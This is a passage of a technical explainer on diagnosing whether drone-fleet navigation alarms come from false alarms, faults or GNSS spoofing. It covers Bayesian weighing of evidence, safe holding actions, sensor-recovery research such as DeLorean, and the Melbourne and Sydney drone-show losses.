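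If the affected drones are far apart but run the same software version, a bad update is a strong possibility. So is a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with a product before it reaches its user. Shrestha and colleagues warn that such tampering may be hard to detect once a mission has begun. Investigators cannot distinguish the two by comparing drones across the fleet, since both spread with the software version. They would have to examine what changed in the code and who changed it.

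The software version may also be only an indirect cause. For example, a new release with a lower alarm threshold can produce more alarms even though the drones fly exactly as before, or an outside attacker may be exploiting a flaw found only in that version. Alarms can also cluster by hardware batch, so the layer should compare component batches as well as software versions.

Machines in the same place often run the same software version. The two Amazon drones that crashed in December 2024 were over the same test range and had received the same software update, so comparing them could not have shown whether the cause was local or a bad update. Investigators attributed the drones' wrong altitude readings to the update.

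Suppose the invented company has ten drones at a harbour and has installed new software on eight of them, as well as on two drones elsewhere. Six of the updated harbour drones then report position jumps within ten minutes. The most informative drones are the two at the harbour with the old software, where jumps would point to the location, and the two elsewhere with the new software, where jumps would point to the update. If neither pair has jumps, the cause could still be the location, the update, or a combination such as local interference that only the new software handles badly.

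The company could make such cases easier to diagnose by installing each update on a few randomly chosen drones at every site and keeping some drones on the old version for a while. Attestation can help confirm which version each drone is running, since a compromised drone may report the wrong one.

A fleet with no unusual behaviour may still be compromised. Shrestha and colleagues describe how a virus infected systems for US Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in 2011 and recorded pilots' keystrokes during missions. An infection that only records information may leave every aircraft flying normally, so comparing their flight paths would not reveal it.

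## Combining the evidence into a verdict

In the invented fleet, one drone's satellite position disagrees with its inertial and camera estimates. The adjudication layer can check whether the disagreement lasts, whether nearby drones have it too, and whether the satellite signal has become stronger. No single check can identify the cause, so the layer has to weigh all the results along with how often each cause occurs.

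### A worked example

At the alarm threshold chosen earlier, the fleet has about 14.4 false alarms, 0.38 alarms from faults and 0.0076 alarms from attacks per day. Overlooking such rates is the base-rate fallacy. *Hybrid Intrusion Detection and Prediction multiAgent System HIDPAS* (2009) cites a well-known paper by Axelsson that explained what the fallacy means for intrusion detection.

Bayes' rule converts the daily rates into each cause's share of the alarms and updates the shares with every new clue. The layer multiplies each cause's rate by the chance that the cause would produce the observed clue, then divides by the total so that the shares add up to 100%:

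share of cause i = rᵢ × P(clue | i) ÷ Σⱼ rⱼ × P(clue | j)

Suppose a persistence check removes 99% of false alarms and keeps every real anomaly. False alarms fall to 0.144 a day, while the rates of faults and attacks stay the same. Nearby drones then show the same jump. The company puts the chance of that at 0.01 if the cause is a false alarm or a fault, and 0.5 if it is an attack, because a hostile transmitter often reaches more than one aircraft. The receiver also measures a rise in signal power, which the company gives a chance of 0.05 for a false alarm or a fault and 0.6 for an attack.

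| Evidence so far | False alarm | Fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.05% |
| The disagreement persists | 27.1% | 71.5% | 1.4% |
| Nearby drones show the same jump | 15.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Signal power rises | 2.8% | 7.5% | 89.7% |

Only the ratios between the chances matter. Persistence is equally likely for a fault and an attack, so a fault is still 50 times as likely as an attack after that check. The jump in nearby drones is 50 times as likely in an attack as in a fault, which makes the two causes equally likely.

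The calculation also assumes that each alarm has one cause. A drone that has a broken receiver and is also under attack would need its own column.

### Clues with a shared cause

The 89.7% figure is too high because the last step treats the power rise as unrelated to the jump in nearby drones. A leaking signal simulator, like the one at the 2017 conference in Portland, could cause both without hostile intent. Such transmitters would account for many of the rare false alarms and faults that affect several drones at once.

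Suppose signal power rises in 40% of those faults and false alarms instead of 5%. The final shares are then 13.2% for a false alarm, 34.7% for a fault and 52.1% for an attack. The two clues may also occur together more often in attacks, since a strong transmitter reaches more drones. Raising the probability of a power rise in an attack from 60% to 80% brings the attack share to 59.2%, still far below the 89.7% found under the 5% assumption. If a power rise always accompanied the jump in nearby drones, whatever the cause, it would add no information and the attack share would stay at 42.0%.

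The persistence check can introduce a similar error. False alarms that pass it are more likely to come from lasting reflections or interference, which can also affect nearby drones, than from random noise. If these false alarms have a 0.05 chance of a shared jump, the attack share after that clue is 25.7% instead of 42.0%.

One remedy is to describe the causes in more detail. *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (Wesson, Gross and colleagues, 2017) classifies satellite signals as clean, reflected, spoofed or jammed. Its detector measures the signal's received power and distortion. The paper treats these two measurements as independent for an interfering signal of a given strength, delay and phase, then averages over many possible interfering signals. Because strength affects both measurements, the average preserves the link between them. The invented company could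 similarly divide false alarms into reflections, harmless transmitters and random noise.

Repeated alarms from one detector are not independent either. A CUSUM carries its sum forward, so one alert makes another more likely at the next step. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) therefore models the chance of an alert as depending on whether there was one at the previous step. Without this correction, a single long reflection could be counted as many separate pieces of evidence.

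### The cost of a wrong response

The most probable cause does not always determine the best response. Let p be the probability of an attack, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of wrongly assuming one. Ignoring the possibility of an attack costs pM on average, while responding to an attack costs (1 − p)F. The attack response is cheaper when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing an attack is 20 times as bad as wrongly assuming one, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the worked example, with persistence as the only evidence, the attack share is 1.4%, which is below the threshold. Once nearby drones show the same jump, even the cautious estimate of 25.7% is well above it. The company can then choose its response without settling whether the final share is 52.1% or 89.7%.

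The formula covers a choice between two responses and counts a correct response as costing nothing. With more options, the layer needs a table of costs and should choose the response with the lowest average cost. Wesson and colleagues propose these values:

| Detector's decision | Signal is clean | Signal is reflected | Signal is spoofed | Signal is jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
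| Reflected | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Spoofed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Jammed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Confusing spoofing with jamming does little harm because the receiver withholds its position in both cases. If the signal could only be clean or spoofed, these penalties would give a threshold of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, which is six times the invented fleet's threshold. The right ratio of penalties depends on the response, since needlessly grounding 50 drones does more harm than needlessly switching to the camera for a minute.

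The final version makes some penalties for misclassification depend on how much harm the interference does. In simulation, it identified 87% of spoofed signals and 98% of jammed ones. It labelled 88% of reflected signals as clean, largely because mild reflections do little harm.

They also tested it on 27 recordings of satellite signals, six of them from spoofing scenarios. It raised an alarm in every spoofing or jamming attack, with a false-alarm rate below 0.6% for each satellite channel. At one test per second, a rate of 0.6% would still give the invented fleet more than 8,000 false alarms a day. The researchers suggest combining decisions over several seconds, since a spoofing attack takes time to capture a receiver.

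### Expert estimates for Dutch floodgates

A company can measure its false-alarm rate within days, but it may have no record of an attack. Without one, it needs another source for figures such as the 0.5 for nearby drones. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2023), in *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks to distinguish between intentional attacks*, describe how to get them from experts. The experts' estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to evidence and attaches probabilities to each link.

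The group applied this approach to Dutch floodgates in 2021. The problem was a sensor that reports the wrong water level, which could make a gate close and delay cargo ships, or open and cause a flood. The network has three layers:

- Eight background conditions. Easy physical access, easy network access, software in the sensor, missing firmware updates and a lack of data checks favour an attack. Poor maintenance, missing electromagnetic shielding and an exposed location favour a technical failure.
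- The cause, which is either an attack or a technical failure.
- Test results, such as whether the sensor works after cleaning or whether a spare sensor gives a wrong reading too.

Fourteen people contributed to the structure, five in a workshop and nine through a questionnaire. Ten experts then estimated the probabilities, and the researchers averaged their answers with equal weights.

Eight yes-or-no conditions have 256 combinations, far too many for experts to judge one by one. The researchers used a formula that needs only nine numbers:

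P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

Each v from v₁ onwards gives the strength of one condition that favours an attack, and each d gives the strength of one that favours a failure. The term v₀ covers conditions missing from the list. The formula always includes v₀, but it includes the other terms only when their conditions are present. With invented values of v₀ = 0.05, v₁ = 0.4 for easy physical access and d₁ = 0.5 for poor maintenance, the probability of an attack is (1 − 0.95 × 0.6) × 0.5, or 21.5%. Bayes' rule then updates this probability using the test results.

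The researchers tried the network on two invented scenarios. In the first, the sensor was hard for strangers to reach, but it was poorly maintained, its cable had deteriorated, and it worked again after cleaning. The network calculated that technical failure was the more likely cause. In the second, the sensor was well maintained but easy to reach, and a spare sensor also gave wrong readings, and the network calculated that an attack was more likely.

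Both answers are sensible, but they mainly confirm that the network reproduces the experts' reasoning. The researchers did not test it on real incidents. They had no floodgate or suitable test site available, the incident records were confidential, and experts in the sector reported few or no attacks.

The network also has no category for a false alarm, so it has to divide all the probability between attack and failure. A drone company could reuse the three-layer structure and, before take-off, fill in conditions such as firmware age. It would need new probabilities, because the experts gave theirs for one type of floodgate at one threat level.

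### Learning from labelled examples

Machine learning can replace expert estimates with patterns from past cases, if there are enough cases with known causes. *Classifying network abnormalities into faults and attacks in IoT-based cyber physical systems* applied it to networked devices in 2020. In *Distinguishing Sensor Faults and Malicious Attacks in Connected Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, Das, Griffith and Rathore (2026) studied the problem in connected vehicles, which exchange data by radio.

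Examples of attacks are scarce. At its assumed rates, the invented company would detect about 140 faults a year but only three attacks. Researchers therefore often use simulated examples. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) compares 12 learned models on faults and attacks in a simulated electricity substation. In *Multi-Head Attention Machine Learning for Fault Classification*, Kundur and Aljanaideh sort problems in a convoy of vehicles into five classes that include faulty actuators, two kinds of attack, and drunk or distracted drivers. *Fault Classification in Mixed Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicle Platoons*, a thesis on the same classifier, describes training and testing it on speeds from a simulated convoy.

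Researchers can simulate as many attacks as they want, but only of the kinds they think to program. High accuracy on simulated attacks may therefore be weak evidence that a system can recognize a new kind.

*An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* (2025) combines several intrusion-detection datasets. Its failures, such as broken engines and accelerometers, come from a simulated drone, while its attacks come from separate collections. A classifier trained on this mixture to tell faults from attacks could learn to recognise which dataset a record came from instead of what caused the anomaly.

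The 1,396 real flights that Kabaoglu and Sariel collected have no separate label for attacks. The class for satellite-position anomalies includes signal reflections, damaged antennas and spoofed positions, and contains only 41 flights.

Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, train only on unattacked measurements, so they need no attack data. Their method identifies and removes data altered by an attacker. But a model trained only on normal data has little basis for distinguishing an altered measurement from one from a broken sensor. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, had already pointed out that most anomaly detectors for industrial systems cannot distinguish attacks from faults.

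A classifier's result also depends on the mix of faults and attacks in its training examples. Suppose it learns from equal numbers of each, then gives a new case a 90% chance of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. In the invented fleet, faults are 50 times as common as attacks, so the corrected odds are 9 to 50, or a 15% chance of an attack. A company that relied on the uncorrected 90% would often isolate drones that needed repair.

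Methods are also hard to compare. Ahsan and colleagues say they had no appropriate baseline for their method of telling faults from attacks, because earlier work had not combined physical measurements with software records. A shared set of incidents with confirmed causes would probably help more than another classifier.

### Vision and language models as robot monitors

Vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, can detect failures with few or no labelled examples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines one of these models with a second detector. Sentinel needs only recordings of successful runs and a written description of the task, and it found more than 97% of previously unknown failures in tests with simulated and real robots.

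These monitors usually determine whether a task is failing, not why. *RoboMonitor* (2026) uses camera images and the task instruction to predict a task's current phase and whether the task has failed or is complete. The two goals that *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) sets for a monitor are few false alarms and early detection, not identifying the cause.

In a test in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a vision-language model reports at each step whether a robot is in a failure state and briefly explains why. The explanation might help an operator, but it isn't based on any evidence about the robot's software or radio signals. The test also counts a whole run as a failure if the model reports a failure at any step. If each step of a successful run had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, 87% of successful 200-step runs would trigger an alarm.

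*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a method that does look for evidence of an attack, for robots whose controllers turn images and instructions directly into movements. An attacker can place a printed pattern in view that makes the controller misjudge where the robot's arm is. The defence uses the arm's joint positions and the camera's calibration to calculate where the arm should appear, then compares this with where the controller's vision model perceives it. A mismatch may reveal the pattern, but a knocked camera could presumably cause one too.

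An adjudication layer could use a language model to infer the probable cause from the logs, sensor data and fleet comparisons. The company would still need incidents with known causes to measure how often the model was right.

### Changing attack rates

The attack rate is the least certain number in the worked example and can change quickly. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* reports that spoofing disrupted US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border. If the invented fleet moved to a place with 100 times its usual attack rate, the attack share based on persistence alone would be 59%.

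A much smaller increase in the attack rate would change the response. With the 4.8% threshold, the layer should treat every persistent alarm as a possible attack once the rate is about three and a half times the assumed one. The company could not easily rule out such a rate, because even after 100 days without an attack, the 95% upper confidence limit would be nearly four times the assumed rate.

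Wesson and colleagues suggest raising the assumed probability of spoofing when a receiver enters an area where spoofers have been active. They use 5% to represent a heightened threat. With their simulated error rates, a "spoofed" label would be correct about 92% of the time at that probability, but only about 2% of the time if attackers spoofed one signal in 10,000.

A company should set the assumed attack rate separately for each place and period, and check whether its response would change if the rate were several times higher. It should update the rate only from incidents with confirmed causes. If the layer learned from its own verdicts, a few mistaken attack verdicts would raise the assumed rate and lead to more mistakes.

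### Attackers who imitate faults

An attacker can tailor an attack to the layer's checks, so the chances in a Bayesian calculation depend partly on what the attacker knows.

Suppose the disagreement persists, but no nearby drone shows a jump and the signal power stays level. With the chances used earlier, the attack share falls from 1.4% to 0.3%. But those chances describe a typical attacker. If the attacker can always avoid both clues, the attack share stays at about 1.5%. The layer should therefore give little weight to the absence of a clue that an attacker can easily suppress.

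Rathore, Jasti and Griffith, in *Distinguishing Sensor Faults and Attacks in Connected Vehicle Networks Using Two-Step Verification*, propose a test that an attacker could exploit. In their simulation of eight vehicles, each vehicle reports its neighbours' positions, and repeated errors lower its reputation. A roadside computer then sends a suspect vehicle a mixture of true and altered positions and asks which are true. The researchers assume that a faulty vehicle will make mistakes, while an attacker will answer correctly to stay in the network. One vehicle verified only a third of the positions correctly, so the test classified it as faulty. The test would also classify an attacker as faulty if it deliberately gave wrong answers.

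Checking two clues that an attacker would struggle to hide at the same time, such as the power and distortion of a satellite signal, offers better protection. Wesson and colleagues concede that an attacker who could cancel the genuine signal and replace it would evade both checks, but they consider this extremely difficult in practice.

Attackers may also want the layer to respond. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* warns that attackers can imitate faults to make protective equipment disconnect parts of an electricity network unnecessarily. A low threshold such as 4.8% creates a similar risk if the response grounds drones, because an attacker could ground them just by making an attack seem possible.

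### When to leave the cause undetermined

A verdict of "fault" or "attack" should hold under reasonable changes to its assumptions. In the worked example, the attack share is 89.7% if the clues are independent and 52.1% if they are not. A company that requires 90% confidence under both assumptions should record the cause as undetermined. It should still guard against an attack, because both figures are far above the 4.8% threshold for a response.

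Some evidence doesn't distinguish between the causes. When buildings block much of a genuine satellite signal, its reflections can look like weak spoofing. Wesson and colleagues therefore don't apply their test when the signal quality drops by more than 6 decibels but its power isn't unusually high. Similarly, if the layer has lost contact with nearby drones, it should leave them out of the calculation instead of assuming that they are flying normally.

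A verdict of "false alarm" can also come too early. A slow drift may raise no alarm for minutes, so a quiet period does not prove that the problem has gone.

The layer should seek more evidence only if the result could change its decision. Suppose a test detects 90% of attacks and gives a false positive in 5% of other cases. If 42% of cases are attacks, choosing the more probable answer after the test reduces the chance of error from 42% to about 7%. If only 1.4% are attacks, the test does not reduce the chance of error, because an attack is still only 20% likely after a positive result. But if missing an attack is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a 20% chance is enough to justify an attack response, so the test could still be worthwhile.

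Andersson and Dán use a similar principle to decide when a machine should make a small movement to test a sensor. They show in a simplified model that testing is most useful when the probability of an attack is in a middle range, and may never be worthwhile if its drawbacks are large. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, they tuned this range to between 50% and 59%. After an attack on the wheel sensor ended, testing showed sooner than passive monitoring that the sensor was no longer under attack. Their model has no category for faults, so it would treat a broken sensor as an attacked one.

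Sometimes the cause stays unclear even with a complete recording. Kabaoglu and Sariel had human experts label their 1,396 flights, and the experts marked 141 as "Uncategorized". An adjudication layer with only a few seconds of data will probably leave some cases open too. In the invented fleet, only about one alarm every two days passes the persistence check, which is few enough for the company to investigate each one while the drone carries out a holding action.

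## Acting before the cause is known

The layer must choose a holding action based on how much time is left before the drone hits something and which parts of the drone are still reliable.

### A time budget

Suppose one of the invented company's drones is inspecting a power line in a corridor with 50 metres to spare on each side. Its satellite fix begins to drift sideways at 2 metres per second. The autopilot follows the fix, so the drone moves off course at the same rate and leaves the corridor after 50 ÷ 2 = 25 seconds.

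| Step | Time taken | Time left afterwards | Distance off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects the error | 5 s | 20 s | 10 m |
| Alarm travels to the operator and the reply travels back | 2 s | 18 s | 14 m |
| Operator decides | 30 s | None; 12 s too late | 74 m |

More generally, let m be the margin in metres and g the rate at which the error grows. Asking the operator first works only if

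t_detect + t_link + t_operator + t_action ≤ m ÷ g

where t_action is the time the chosen manoeuvre takes. Even if the manoeuvre took no time, this operator would be fast enough only for errors that grow by less than 50 ÷ 37, or about 1.4 metres per second. A holding action that the drone starts by itself needs only t_detect + t_action. With 2 seconds to brake, that comes to 7 seconds.

g is rarely known when the alarm sounds, and an operator who usually answers in 15 seconds will sometimes take 30. The machine should therefore hold before asking the operator, who must have authorized it to do so in advance. Holding can also cause problems, as when Waymo's stopped taxis added to San Francisco's congestion, so the first action should disrupt little and be easy to reverse.

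Slow detection can use up most of the time available to act. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, added small, persistent errors to the sensors of drones and ground robots that had a CUSUM detector. When the errors affected every sensor, the detector raised an alarm within 3.3 seconds. When they affected only the satellite position, it could take 15 to 18 seconds. In the corridor, that would leave the operator 5 to 8 seconds.

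### What each holding action depends on

A holding action helps only if it stops or slows the error's growth. Hovering on the false fix does neither, because the drone keeps moving at 2 metres per second while it reports that it is standing still.

| Action | What must still work | After a fault | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Speed estimate, motors | Usually safe | Usually safe for a short time, but sideways drift may continue |
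| Hover | A sensor that detects drift, spare thrust, battery | Safe unless one of these has failed | Safe only without the false sensor |
| Land | Height estimate, motors, clear ground below | Usually safe if the height is right | Safe only without the false sensor and where nobody hostile can reach the drone |
| Return home | Position, heading, battery, clear route | Safe if navigation still works | Unsafe with a false position |
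| Switch to other sensors | An independent estimate of the drone's motion | Safe for a limited time | Safe for a limited time if the other sensors are genuine |

Every action in the table also needs a working controller, so a separate backup has to take over if an intruder controls the autopilot.

Slowing from 10 to 2 metres per second cuts the drone's braking distance from 10 metres to 0.4. This helps with obstacles ahead but not with the sideways drift.

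Landing can be dangerous, though it looks like the safest choice because the drone only has to go down. A descent from 60 metres at 2 metres per second takes 30 seconds, and a drone that steers by the false fix drifts another 60 metres sideways in that time. A wrong height reading can be worse, as with the Amazon drones that cut their motors in mid-air. Dash and colleagues add that a drone that lands automatically may come down in a dangerous place or fall into an attacker's hands.

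Returning home depends on the most parts. A one-minute flight on the false fix would end about 130 metres from the landing pad.

Switching to other sensors is the best first step in the corridor, but the drone must also correct the errors that the false fix has already caused in its estimates. If the navigation filter has accepted the drift as real, its velocity estimate may be wrong by up to 2 metres per second. Inertial sensors that start from that estimate carry the error forward, and the drone still leaves the corridor after 25 seconds.

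The remedy is to go back to a position and velocity stored before the drift began and recalculate from there without satellite data. With the inertial error used earlier, 0.05 metres per second squared, the new estimate is wrong by ½ × 0.05 × t² metres after t seconds. If the drone stops where it is, 10 metres off course, it has 40 metres of margin left, and the error uses this up 40 seconds after the drift began. The operator's answer arrives just before then, at 37 seconds. A downward-facing camera that limits the speed error to 0.1 metres per second would extend the time available from 40 seconds to several minutes.

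The drone should keep receiving the satellite fix even after it stops using the fix to steer. Wan and colleagues run two estimators. One uses the satellite data only to detect whether the attack is continuing, and the other controls the drone without that data. The drone can return to normal navigation once the two estimates agree again. An attacker could presumably make them agree on purpose, so a cautious layer would wait for further evidence that the fix is sound.

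Wan and colleagues also propose leaving the area. Their software estimates the transmitter's location from changes in signal strength as the drone moves, then plans a route out of the transmitter's range before the position error grows too large. There may be no such route, and if the cause is a broken receiver, there is no transmitter to escape. Leaving is therefore a poor first response, but it may be useful once the evidence points to counterfeit signals.

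The choice also depends on how often the alarm is false. The fleet has about 14 false alarms a day, so landing after every alarm would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. The company could land a drone only when its alarm passes the persistence check or when it is running out of time or battery.

### Two drone shows over water

On 14 July 2023, a light show in Melbourne launched 500 small drones over Victoria Harbour, and 427 went into the water. An early account by TII said as many as 440 had attempted emergency landings and blamed a technical glitch. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB)'s final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, instead attributed the losses to wind. The drones could operate in winds of up to 8 metres per second, but they met winds of 18.5 metres per second.

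Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 of them were reporting that they were out of position. The pilot sent a command to hold position but had not selected any drones to receive it, so it failed. A second command to hold position reached the swarm more than a minute after those reports. By then the motors could not provide enough lift to hold position against the wind, and most of the drones sank into the harbour. The pilot's screen still showed many of them as hovering when the ground station lost contact with them.

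The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so commanding the whole swarm to return would probably have caused multiple collisions, according to the ATSB. The pilot instead tried to recall the drones with the most serious errors one at a time.

The ATSB also considered whether someone had interfered with the swarm. It ruled out counterfeit satellite signals because the positions on the pilot's screen matched security-camera footage. The records also showed no commands except those from the pilot and the drones' own software. The best clue to the real cause was the wind speed, which the software displayed in the corner of the screen. Neither pilot knew about the display, and it gave no warning when the wind passed the limit. Both said they would have ended the show if they had noticed.

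Checking the wind before the layer ordered the hover would have shown that the hover might fail. The swarm's software already estimated the wind from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position, so this check needed no new sensor. It would have been most useful before the swarm left the launch area, while the drones were still over land.

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones fell during a show of up to 1,000 in Sydney. Skymagic, the operator, blamed an unexpected change in radio frequency after take-off, according to Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*. The change made some drones' positions less accurate, and those drones began landing automatically. The pilots stopped the rest of the fleet in the air while they assessed the situation, then brought the unaffected drones home.

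Skymagic saw no sign of foul play but said it was still investigating all possibilities. ATSB (2026) also opened an investigation, with a final report due in the last quarter of the year. The radio explanation comes from the company whose drones fell, and it does not establish what caused the change in frequency.

If Skymagic's account is right, stopping the fleet was a good example of holding before deciding, because it gave the pilots time to separate the drones that could navigate home from those that could not. The automatic landings also worked as designed, but under that design drones came down in the harbour.

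Water is sometimes the right place to land, however. The operator of the Melbourne show preferred to fly over waterways because they kept the public away, and a drone in the harbour is better than one in a crowd. In Sydney, some drones came down on land. *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions* (Clarke, 2026) quotes a harbour worker who heard them smash onto a concrete marina. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), point out that the safest landing site is not always the closest one. A landing rule should prioritise the safety of people on the ground over saving the drone, and use a map of the area as well as the drone's height.

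### Holding without the suspect sensor

An attacker who can trigger a predictable fail-safe gains some control over the machine. Designers can limit that control by choosing fail-safe actions that do not rely on the sensor in doubt. A drone with a suspect satellite fix can use its camera to stay still, its barometer to hold its height and a downward-facing distance sensor to land.

When no spare sensor is available, software can sometimes substitute for one. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone whose height reading is too high because it receives false satellite data. Without intervention, the drone descends until it reaches the ground. The recovery software detects that the reported height does not fit the drone's commands, replaces it with a height predicted by a physical model, and returns the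 drone to a safe altitude.

A version that ignored only the false sensor performed slightly better than one that ignored every sensor, and it brought the drone closer to the middle of its target area. But it requires identifying which sensor is false.

### Finding the bad sensor and flying on the rest

Dash and colleagues built a system called DeLorean to identify the bad sensors after an alarm. It covers satellite receivers, gyroscopes, accelerometers, magnetometers and barometers. For each quantity these sensors measure, such as position or rotation speed, the software calculates the change between successive steps. It flags a sensor if two changes in a row exceed the normal median plus three standard deviations. Requiring two helps filter out brief disturbances.

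DeLorean then disconnects the flagged sensors and keeps using the others. To replace the missing values, it starts from a state stored before the alarm and uses a model of the vehicle to calculate what should have happened since. It stores states in blocks of 15 to 18.5 seconds, long enough to detect a slow satellite error within one block, and discards the block in which the alarm occurs.

In simulation, the researchers compared DeLorean with a method that disconnects every sensor after an alarm. They also tested DeLorean on three real drones and a wheeled robot. A run counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling.

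| Sensor types attacked | All sensors disconnected, simulation | DeLorean, simulation | DeLorean, real vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% | 80–90% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 80% |

With one sensor type under attack, DeLorean lengthened the mission by 2.4%, compared with 14.5% for the other method. With all five types under attack, the two methods do the same thing because no good sensor remains. Two earlier systems that relied on predictive models crashed in every simulated run with three or more types under attack.

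Disconnecting all the sensors can also cause dangerous movements. In one test on a real drone, false satellite and accelerometer readings began during take-off. The method that ignored all the sensors could not detect that the drone had reached its target height of 10 metres, and the drone climbed to 18 metres. In a similar flight with DeLorean, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its planned path.

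DeLorean labels the flagged sensors as attacked, but its rule would also flag many broken sensors. This hardly matters for a holding action, since the drone should stop using a bad sensor whether it is broken or under attack. The layer can determine the cause while the drone flies using its other sensors.

The results are less convincing for the slow drift in the corridor. DeLorean's thresholds for a change in satellite position ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 metres per step. A drift of 2 metres per second adds at most 2 metres in a step of one second or less, so the diagnosis might not flag it, even after another detector had raised the alarm. In a test on a simulated drone, a gradually growing error went undetected for about 15 seconds and left the stored states off by 3.28 metres, but the drone still recovered.

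The researchers lacked the equipment for physical attacks, so they altered the sensor readings in software. They also left out obstacles and assumed that each flight began without an attack. During recovery, the real vehicles used 14% to 22% more battery, which could be too much for a drone near the end of its flight.

DeLorean also reduced the effect of false alarms. In 20 simulated flights per method with wind but no attack, existing detectors raised false alarms in 15% to 20% of flights, while DeLorean wrongly blamed a sensor in 5%. That 5% is a single flight, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

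Andersson and Dán also found that ignoring every sensor is risky. Their software records which sensors contribute to each part of the machine's estimated state, uses the pattern of alerts to identify the sensors under attack, and recalculates recent estimates without them. They compared it with a method that relied entirely on predictions after an alarm, and even signaled the end of the attack to that method. In the longer attacks, the simulated pole fell every time with the prediction-only method because its errors kept growing. Removing the bad sensors led to considerably fewer falls.

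Some newer methods need less duplicate hardware. *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses several versions of a controller for cars that drive in a coordinated group. The versions take different sensor readings but calculate the same command when all the readings are genuine. By comparing their commands, the system can find one bad sensor and recover a correct command without three copies of each sensor. The method assumes that an attacker controls only one sensor at a time. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which a system can calculate its exact state even when more than half its sensors are under attack. A drone designer would need to check that those conditions hold for their aircraft.

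A fleet can also share good measurements. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies false signals that shift a whole swarm together, so the drones' relative positions still look right. Some of the drones have an independent position reference, called an anchor, and the others use those drones to correct their own positions. In simulation, the attack produced an error of 3.6 metres after 400 seconds. Recovery reduced the error to 0.45 metres for drones with an anchor and 0.56 metres for those without.

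Anchors can also be wrong, so if they all disagree with the satellite fixes, either could be at fault. Adding one sensor of a different type showed which was wrong in all 40 tests of this case. This is a good reason to fit a few of the invented fleet's drones with an extra kind of sensor, even if the company cannot afford it for all 50.

A drone that has stopped using a suspect sensor still needs a safe destination. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues note that existing recovery methods rely on destinations chosen before the mission, and fail if those places are missing or temporarily unsafe. They propose using a language model that can interpret images to choose a landing site from the drone's camera view, such as an empty roof instead of a crowded one. The model might choose an unsafe or unreachable site, so they plan to add a separate check of its choice. They have not yet tested the full system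 or settled when the drone should resume normal flight or ask a human for help.

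## Handing the decision to an operator

Once a drone is holding safely, an operator may have minutes to decide what to do next. People can recognise a place, phone a colleague at the site or notice that a situation makes no sense. But they are slow, and in a fleet they divide their attention among many machines. The adjudication layer therefore has to send operators questions they can answer well, and limit how many it sends at once.

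### Comparing the camera with the map

In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues at Duke University used a simulation to test whether operators could recognise a false satellite position by eye. Each participant supervised several drones. A map showed each drone at its reported position, while the camera showed the view from its true position. At random moments, the software prompted the participant to judge whether the two matched. The 36 participants attempted this 641 times, mostly by comparing roads.

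| Feature compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Overall, participants were right about 83% of the time. The advantage of roads may be a coincidence, because even if every attempt was independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large between roads and the other two features about one time in ten. Participants also chose what to compare, so they may have used roads where the answer was already easier to see. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) modelled the participants' behaviour and identified two main detection strategies. They found no significant difference in accuracy between strategies.

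An operator's answer that is right 83% of the time is useful evidence, but it does not establish the cause. In the invented fleet, the shares after the persistence check were 27.1% for a false alarm, 71.5% for a fault and 1.4% for an attack. Suppose the drone's reported position is correct in every false alarm and wrong in every fault and attack. If the operator then reports that the camera and map do not match, the shares become 7.1% for a false alarm, 91.1% for a fault and 1.8% for an attack. A fault is still about 50 times as likely as an attack, because both put the drone in the wrong place on the map.

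The question also has to suit the size of the error the operator needs to detect. The Duke participants decided whether two views showed the same place, so their answers give little evidence of whether they would notice a drift of 10 metres. For a drone above a power line, a better question would be whether the line is still directly below.

### Scheduling checks under a workload limit

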